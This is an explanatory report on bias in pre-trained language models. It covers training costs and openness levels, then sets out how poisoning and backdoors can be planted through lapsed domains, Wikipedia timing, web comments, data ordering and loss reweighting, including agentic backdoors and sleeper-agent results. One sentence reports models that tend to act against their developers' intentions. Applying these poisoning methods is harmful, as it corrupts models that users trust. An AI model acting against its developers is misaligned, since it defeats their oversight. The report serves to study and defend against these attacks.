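# Trust in pre-trained large language models: checking for planted and unintended bias

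## Why most users depend on models that others trained

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one and repeats. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation services run on such models. The organisations that offer these services usually did not train the model themselves. They rent access to a developer's model, or download one and adapt it. Either way, they inherit whatever the model learned in training, including any slant towards a company, party or country. They have rarely seen the training text, so they have to check for bias after training, using whatever evidence the developer chose to publish.

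### From text to weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They are random before training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then calculates a penalty called the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, the penalty is 0.69 if p was 1/2 and 4.6 if p was 1/100. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

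Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a raw pre-trained model compresses text. It does not measure truth or fairness. If the collected text repeats a false sentence ten thousand times, the loss falls when the model learns to reproduce that sentence, just as it would for a true one. The model therefore learns the text's biases in the same way it learns grammar and geography.

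Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows the scale of training a model, because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break about 37,000 years to read. Two much shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question-answering text, and the other on long documents, so that the model can handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

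Post-training, the later set of stages, produces that behaviour. Ai2 trained the base model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good attempts. Post-training can introduce its own biases, but it starts from weights that pre-training has already shaped.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Ai2 released all of its intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can look for the point in training when a behaviour first appeared. They can't do this if a developer publishes only the finished model.

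### What training costs

Ettinger and colleagues also give an unusually complete account of their costs. From the start of training to evaluation, the 32-billion-weight "Think" model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Base-model training took around 47 days, with 9.5 on half the cluster, 35 on all of it, and the rest on the two short stages. Post-training took about nine days, and the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The total includes time lost to crashes but no substantial research, because the team was applying a recipe it had already worked out.

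That omission matters a great deal for developers nearer the frontier. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) used company disclosures and their own estimates to put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. Roughly $500 million of that, 9.6%, paid for the final runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 had to disclose their spending, and final runs took about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The error bars are wide because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each run from the number of arithmetic operations it took.

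Developing a large model requires paying for research staff as well as computing. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost, hardware for 47–67%, and energy for the small remainder. The paper also found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

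Developers usually keep the size of individual training runs secret, so most of the newer dollar figures are company totals that mix training with other uses. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware analysis of the company's stock-market filing. By the third quarter, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, Epoch AI reports.

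Outside estimates of the compute used in single training runs call for some caution. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and that most of those released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, adds that this count includes post-training.

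Denain and Wu's conversion formula gives a rough idea of what such a run costs:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This estimate assumes Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, 15–35% utilisation during pre-training, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip per hour. At those rates, 10^26 operations cost $120 million to $560 million, or about 40 to 200 times the Olmo 3 bill. The range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Anthropic uses several other kinds of chip and reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. The word "most" also means that Anthropic's largest models could have exceeded 10^26 operations.

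A user who distrusts a supplied model could train it again from the declared data, but this would cost more than the final-run figure. The user would also need a cluster, engineers who can keep a thousand chips working through repeated crashes, and money for failed attempts. If the recipe is public, the user would not have to repeat the original research programme. Denain and Wu point out that a follower who learns what works can reproduce results for a fraction of the first developer's outlay. Retraining Olmo 3 would therefore cost somewhere above $2.75 million, which a large company or a ministry could afford. For a frontier model, the user has neither the data nor the recipe and would have to redo much of the experimentation.

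Anyone who can train an equivalent model no longer needs the one under suspicion, so retraining as a check makes sense mainly for someone who checks on behalf of many users, such as a regulator or a consortium. Even then, the new model would not match the original exactly, because training twice on the same data yields different weights, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. The new model would also carry over anything planted in the data.

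### What developers publish

Most organisations therefore build on available models, and the freely downloadable ones are good enough to justify this. The most capable of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A downloaded model also stays available, whereas access to a hosted one can be cut off. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich recall that US export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some models that countries build to reduce their dependence still start from foreign ones. Bulgaria's BgGPT continues the training of Google's Gemma 2, and version 3 of Singapore's SEA-LION starts from Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

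Models can be open to different degrees. Zingg and colleagues distinguish three things a developer may publish or withhold: the weights, the training data, and the pipeline, meaning the code and documentation for filtering the data, training the model and evaluating it. The table follows their classification as of October 2026.

| Level | Examples | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4 | Answers to prompts |
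| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 | Answers and weights |
| Weights and pipeline | Spain's ALIA | Answers, weights and code |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 | Answers, weights and training text |
| Weights, data and pipeline | Ai2's Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | All of these |

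Most popular downloadable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights but their training data are unpublished. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and all or nearly all of its training data. For example, a small fraction of SmolLM3's training data is not public, and Nvidia withholds some of Nemotron 3's because it lacks the right to redistribute them. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and those pages can change or vanish. Developers also train on text written by other language models, which may be closed, so a bias could come from a source that no one outside can inspect.

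Developers have solid commercial reasons for keeping training data private. High-quality proprietary text improves a model, but its owners seldom let developers publish it. Publishing training data also lets anyone search it for copyrighted or personal material, which makes a lawsuit easier to bring. Zingg and colleagues report that this legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. An unpublished dataset is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

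Users of a closed model can only test it through its interface. Zingg and colleagues list the available checks: comparing answers to prompts, re-running benchmarks, and behavioural fingerprinting, which tests whether the model is still the same one. Users must also trust the developer to serve the advertised model and not change its behaviour in a later update. Users who can download a model's weights avoid this worry because the file on their disk does not change.

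### Planted and unintended bias

A bias is a model's systematic tendency, over many comparable requests, to favour or disfavour some person, group, product, state or viewpoint more than the requests and the facts justify. What counts as justified is harder to establish for some questions than for others. A tester can measure which of two databases is faster, but for a question about immigration policy, somebody has to decide what a balanced answer would look like before anyone can measure a departure from it.

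Unintended bias is a side effect of how a developer collected, filtered and repeated training text. Planted bias is a tilt or hidden behaviour that someone put into the model on purpose, usually by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose. A planted bias may operate all the time, as when a model always describes one manufacturer slightly more favourably. It may also be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. A hidden loyalty is a trained disposition to covertly favour a particular person, company or state.

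Planted and unintended bias can look identical. Suppose two models both recommend the same cloud provider in seven cases out of ten. One may have learned this from the many tutorials for that provider on the web, and the other from documents that the provider's marketing department wrote to influence models. Behavioural tests can detect the bias in both, but only the history of the training data can show which was planted. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants balanced recommendations, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the developer's next model. Even the history can be ambiguous. Zingg and colleagues observe that a confirmed backdoor is hard to attribute to the developer, who may have collected data that another party had already poisoned.

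### Who could plant one

Zingg and colleagues sort the people who might attack a language model into four classes, three of which can put a bias into the model. The fourth, the inference-time adversary, only supplies input to a finished model, for example to get forbidden instructions from it. This leaves the weights unchanged, so this adversary cannot add a bias.

An external poisoner has no access to the developer's systems and can work in two ways. The first is to publish poisoned text where developers are likely to collect it, such as forums, websites and code repositories. This attacker controls a tiny share of the training data and does not know whether or when a developer will gather it, but a few poisoned documents can be enough. The second is to alter the weights of a finished open-weight model and offer the result under the original name, perhaps on a site that imitates the real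 download page. Because this happens after training, the user's copy can be corrupt even if the developer's data and procedures are sound.

A malicious insider works for an otherwise honest developer. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned post-training data so that the model writes code with security holes. The insider has direct access to the data, the training code or the weights, but must get past code review, data audits, access controls and pre-release tests.

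Finally, the developer itself may be the adversary. Nobody is better placed to manipulate the model, because the developer controls the data, the training procedure and the released file, and also writes the documentation that users would consult to check them. The model must still seem normal in everyday use and pass whatever audits apply. If the developer also publishes the data and code, it must hide the manipulation there as well. How much harder this makes the manipulation depends on how likely an inspector is to find something in trillions of tokens, and Zingg and colleagues rate that likelihood low.

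### Four claims a cautious user wants checked

The claim that a model is unbiased is too broad to test all at once. It breaks down into four narrower claims, each needing its own kind of evidence.

1. **The file is the one the developer released.** If this holds, nobody has altered the weights between the developer and the user.
2. **The weights came from the declared data and process.** This is a claim about provenance, the record of where a model came from and what was done to it. It can fail if an insider slipped in an extra dataset, or if the developer published one recipe and used another.
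3. **Those data hold nothing planted and no unacceptable skew.** This covers outsiders' poisoned documents as well as the lopsidedness of text that nobody tampered with.
4. **The model behaves accordingly.** On the requests it will meet in use, including rare ones, its output shows no tilt that the user would refuse to accept.

Each of the first three claims can be true of a biased model. A developer can poison a file, sign it and deliver it intact. A developer can also honestly follow the declared process on data that an outsider has poisoned. Zingg and colleagues stress that a model generates new text by design and may produce unsafe answers even when its training data contain no backdoor. The first three claims help a user judge where a bias could have come in and who would have had to lie, but only the fourth concerns what the user cares about.

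Testing behaviour is the only way to check a closed model for bias, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts just twenty tokens long, and a backdoor may respond to a single phrase. A tester can prove that a bias exists by reproducing one biased answer. If a million prompts all produce unbiased answers, that is reassuring about ordinary use but much weaker evidence about a trigger that someone chose precisely because testers would not think of it.

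Inspecting the data can reveal poisoned documents, but an inspector who finds none may have missed some. Automated tools also raise false alarms. A filter with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, meaning that it wrongly flags one of every thousand clean documents, would flag about a million clean documents in a collection of a billion, and somebody would have to review them.

The claim about the file differs in kind because it concerns whether two strings of numbers are identical. A user can check this with a short computation if the developer has published a reliable reference to compare against.

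## How someone can plant a bias during training

An external poisoner must first get text into the training data. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the dataset, and measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to make such edits in practice.

### Getting text into the collection

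Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the content afresh, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. Some domain names lapse in the meantime, and whoever registers a lapsed name controls the content at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. They estimated the cost of the attack for ten image datasets and found that in 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million captioned pictures. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

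To see whether people still downloaded such lists, the team bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request and logged the traffic. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning attempts and found none.

Their other method, frontrunning, is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots of all its articles twice a month, and developers train on them. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it, and the program visits articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the public edit history that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia in a snapshot. Estimates for other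 languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures don't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower them, and the researchers did not test them with real edits.

In response, the builders of six of the datasets now provide a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download program can check it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem. However, enforcing the hash check can discard most of a dataset. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, presumably because site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. This loss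 may be why three datasets published after the disclosure, including the text collection RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

Wikipedia also matters less than it did. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. About 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at comment sections, where people can add text to somebody else's page. They split a comment's journey into three steps and estimated a probability for each:

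P(comment enters the training set) = P(page has a comment section) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The team found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. They replaced real comments with planted ones in copies of those pages, then ran the copies through the software that Ai2 uses. The program that strips menus and layout from a page kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for length, repetition and blocked sites then kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what remained.

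At a rate of 0.13%, about one attempt in 750 would succeed. The true figure is probably lower, because a page with a comment section may still require a login or block automated posts, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. Other developers' filters would give different numbers. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia, but this comparison assumes the attacker tries every page in the archive. They also warn that an attacker could saturate the web's text in a small language more easily than in English.

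How likely planted text is to work also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that one brand was better than another.

### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a simple backdoor takes a near-constant number of poisoned samples, so the attacker's effort shouldn't be measured as a share of the training data. Until then, researchers usually measured it that way and often assumed a share of 0.1%, which for Olmo 3 would mean placing 5.9 billion tokens.

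A team that included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each run at random positions, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds. The smallest runs covered 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion.

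Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the association writes gibberish whenever the phrase appears. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. At a perplexity of 20, each token is on average about as hard to predict as a random pick among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Output was noticeably garbled once perplexity rose by 50.

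With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed at every size. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model was no better protected, although it had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study do show some difference between sizes. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and most weakly, while with 500 the four curves nearly coincide.

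Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when the team put many in the same batch, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases.

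The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The team taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison this took. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. They fitted a formula to these results:

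success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. If *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, β has to rise by only about five to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is not a reliable guide outside the range they tested.

Work from 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number required varies a great deal with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000. General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey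 and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that performance on clean text worsens as a power of the poisoned share.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest behaviour anyone has planted in this way, which is making an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The team pre-trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. In their main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of the test prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the weaker of their two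 triggers.

The figure of 250 documents was measured for a low-stakes behaviour that is unusually easy to learn, in models of up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempted comments, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

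A bias with no trigger might behave differently, because ordinary text contains plenty of competing evidence about two aircraft makers but none about a nonsense phrase. Graf and colleagues tested this case too. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included planted comparisons favouring Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often each model gave the higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted side. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time. Here too, the effect seems to depend more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the text. The smallest model, with 0.01% of its text poisoned, was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its score shifted by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000 planted tokens, at a tenth of that share, and its score shifted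 by 11.1 points.

### Whether post-training removes it

Most users meet a model only after post-training, which might wash out whatever pre-training put in. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first direct test. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, without a reinforcement-learning stage. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

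- **Gibberish after a trigger.** This survived almost completely. The largest effects reached 100% of prompts, and the backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- **Repeating the private prompt after a trigger.** This survived too, and above 1 billion weights it extracted more text than a hand-written attack on a clean model.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger.** Post-training removed it, at least by the safety classifier's measure. The trigger still had an effect, and often made the answers incoherent.
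- **A preference for one product, or a belief in a false fact, with no trigger.** This survived. One 7-billion-weight model, asked after post-training to compare two US states, answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

The last of these is closest to what most people mean by bias, and it affects every user who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues, and later Graf and colleagues, measured it by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. This test is sensitive, but it does not show how often the planted view would come up unprompted in an open conversation.

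Later results conflict with each other. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models further on 2,000 or fewer examples in which the assistant answers German questions in English. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. But the training targeted exactly the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples as well.

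Hu and colleagues used a fuller post-training sequence that included reinforcement learning, contained no poison and assumed no knowledge of the backdoor. The backdoor survived, especially in larger models. One trigger was any ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own computers would supply without any action by the attacker. With this trigger, the agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. The trigger worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their scores on standard benchmarks stayed within a point of a clean model's, so ordinary evaluation would have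 missed the backdoor.

Graf and colleagues saw the reverse trend. Training on clean example answers left about 40% of the planted brand preference in their smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, this training cut the shift in preference from 19.0 points to 2.6.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters, but the variety of the planted text is a likely candidate. Graf and colleagues drew their poison for each run from 40 short texts, so each would have been repeated roughly 20,000 times in training the largest model. Hu and colleagues generated many documents that varied in subject and style. They found that documents stating the planted rule as a fact worked far better than imitation transcripts of the behaviour (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger). Their explanation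 is that a model can later act on what it has learned as knowledge, whereas clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response. If they are right, a planted opinion repeated across many differently worded pages should last longer than the brand preferences Graf and colleagues tested.

These models are all much smaller than commercial ones. Souly and colleagues point out that the best-known evidence from a larger model, Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, concerned backdoors that the researchers added by fine-tuning after pre-training. Those backdoors survived safety training, and did so more often in larger models.

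### Tampering that adds no bad text

Anyone who controls the training process has other options, the simplest of which is to choose what data to leave out. Filters already discard most of the web. In Graf and colleagues' test, only 7.2% of the pages whose natural comments survived extraction passed every filter. Ai2 applies blocklists of sites and sets the passing score for writing quality separately for each topic. These practices are sensible, but someone could easily use them to bias a dataset. If an employee added a few newspapers to the blocklist, an inspector who read the resulting dataset would find only genuine articles, and would see no sign that others were missing unless the developer also published what it had discarded.

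The mix of pre-training text can shape a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pre-training text differed in its content about AI. The models differed in how much they tended to act against their developers' intentions, and this difference persisted through post-training and further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

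Order is another lever. After each batch, the training program changes the weights by a simple rule:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient measures how the loss on that batch responds to each weight, and η is the size of the step. The batch affects the weights only through its gradient, so a clean batch with nearly the same gradient as a poisoned one moves the weights almost as far in the attacker's direction. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that uses this. The attacker adds a trigger to copies of the training images, computes the gradient they would produce, and then trains the model on the unmodified batches whose gradients are closest to it. In the test, 80 such batches were enough to plant a backdoor. With full access to the model and small batches, one trigger worked about as well as it would have with poisoned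 images. The attacker had the most control on inputs unlike the training data, where the model was already making mistakes.

The paper reports similar attacks on language tasks, but a model trained on trillions of tokens would be a much harder target. The attacker has to compute gradients for many candidate batches, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that later clean training would erode the effect. Controlling the order of the training data is probably more useful to someone who can also add poisoned text. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, a long stretch of clean examples after the poison almost eliminated the backdoor. The same poison placed at the end, which only an insider could arrange, could work very well if there was enough of it and the step size had not already shrunk.

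Changes to the training code can do the work of poisoned text without leaving any in the dataset. The code usually gives every token equal weight in the loss. Suppose that an employee adds a weight *w* for each document:

loss = Σ w × (−log p) ÷ Σ w

Setting the training weight *w* to 100 for articles that praise one company has roughly the same effect as showing the model 100 copies of each, even though the stored dataset contains only one. The training code also controls which files the program loads and which answers earn a reward in post-training, so someone could hide a change in many places. Code review might stop an employee acting alone, but not a developer acting as a whole organization, which could use any of these methods to train in a hidden loyalty.

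Data and software from outside the company raise a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues propose defences that assume dataset maintainers and the writers of download programs are honest. In case they are not, the researchers recommend publicly logging every released list and program, so that nobody could secretly give one customer a different version.

### How much access each adversary needs

The data-ordering paper groups training-time attacks by what the attacker must know about the data and the model, and by whether the attack adds or changes data. The table groups the people who might plant a bias by similar criteria.

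| Adversary | Access | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on other people's web pages | None beyond the public web | The wording of the planted text | Which pages the crawler and filters keep, or anything after that |
| Buyer of lapsed domains | The public list of addresses, and as little as $60 a year | The content behind known entries | Who downloads the list, and when |
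| Wikipedia editor | Editing rights and a good sense of timing | An article's text at the moment of copying | Bans, later filtering and the article's share of the training text |
| Dataset maintainer | The files or lists that others download | The data that every customer starts from | Each customer's filters, code and post-training |
| Contractor who writes fine-tuning examples | A paid role outside the developer | Some of the post-training examples | The rest of the examples, and the developer's checks on them |
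| Employee of the developer | Internal permissions, which vary with the role | Data, order or code | Colleagues' review, and stages that other teams run |
| The developer | Complete | Everything from selection to the released file | What outside inspectors choose to examine |

An attacker with more access has less work to do. Graf and colleagues estimate that a commenter needs about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. An employee with write access to the dataset can copy in 250 files. A contractor might need even fewer, since 50 to 90 examples changed GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour. However, Souly and colleagues note that there is much less research on whether attackers could infiltrate contractors than on whether they could poison the web.

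An attacker with more access to the training process can leave less evidence in the training text. A commenter's words have to be in the dataset to have any effect, so an inspector with the full data could in principle find them, although an attacker can also plant a behaviour through text that contains neither the trigger nor the response. If an employee changes only the order or weighting of the data, the text contains no evidence of the change. The evidence is then in the code history and training logs, which the same employee may have permission to edit.

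## How bias arises without anyone intending it

A developer who doesn't intend to bias a model still has to decide which pages to collect, which to discard, how often to repeat each source and what to teach the model after pre-training. Each decision changes the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data, and the model lowers its loss by matching those proportions.

### What the crawl misses

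Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. It has none that require a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, so it misses much of social media. English accounts for 50–60% of web content, and developers usually raise that share further. It makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and about 92.65% of GPT-3's, according to Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but the multilingual collection mC4 has only 600,000 tokens of it, compared with 2.7 trillion of English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

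The same paper describes the English counterpart, C4, as heavy on Wikipedia, patents and American news, with most documents dating from after 2011. Poorer regions are also thinly covered. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average. It also cites a benchmark on which models made many more errors about the economic statistics of poorer countries, and suggests that thin coverage is the likely cause of such gaps.

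Nayeem and Rafiei traced a skew toward American English from pre-training text into finished models. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pre-training collections. American spellings made up between 73% of the matches (in Wikipedia) and 87% (in a collection of books). They then compared ten models' prediction loss on American and British versions of the same passages, keeping only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. Every model had a higher loss on the British versions. Models given a neutral prompt mostly wrote American English, and asking for British English reduced this tendency but did not always remove it.

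Publishers also affect the mix of training data, because they can bar crawlers from their sites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a filtered collection built from Common Crawl. They labelled each outlet as editorially independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT. Controlled outlets' share of the English pages in this set rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled ones changed far less. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that publishers opted out of crawling.

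Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which exaggerates the change somewhat. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Controlled and independent state media together supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift probably matters most on subjects that few other sites cover. Smaller languages are more exposed. State outlets supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and about three-fifths of those pages come from controlled outlets. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is similar to that in Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

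### What the filters remove

The developers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how this affected text in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They ran a classifier over C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%), and reduced the documents that the classifier assigned to African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604 (37%).

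The 37% calls for some caution because the classifier is crude. When native speakers read a sample of the texts it was most confident about, they found features of African American Language in only 23%, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer automated filters on web pages, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of white Americans.

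The text that remains after filtering can misrepresent the people it seems to come from. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts with features of the variety were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from companies' social media accounts. Adding more text like this would raise the group's share of the data but teach the model a caricature of the group's language.

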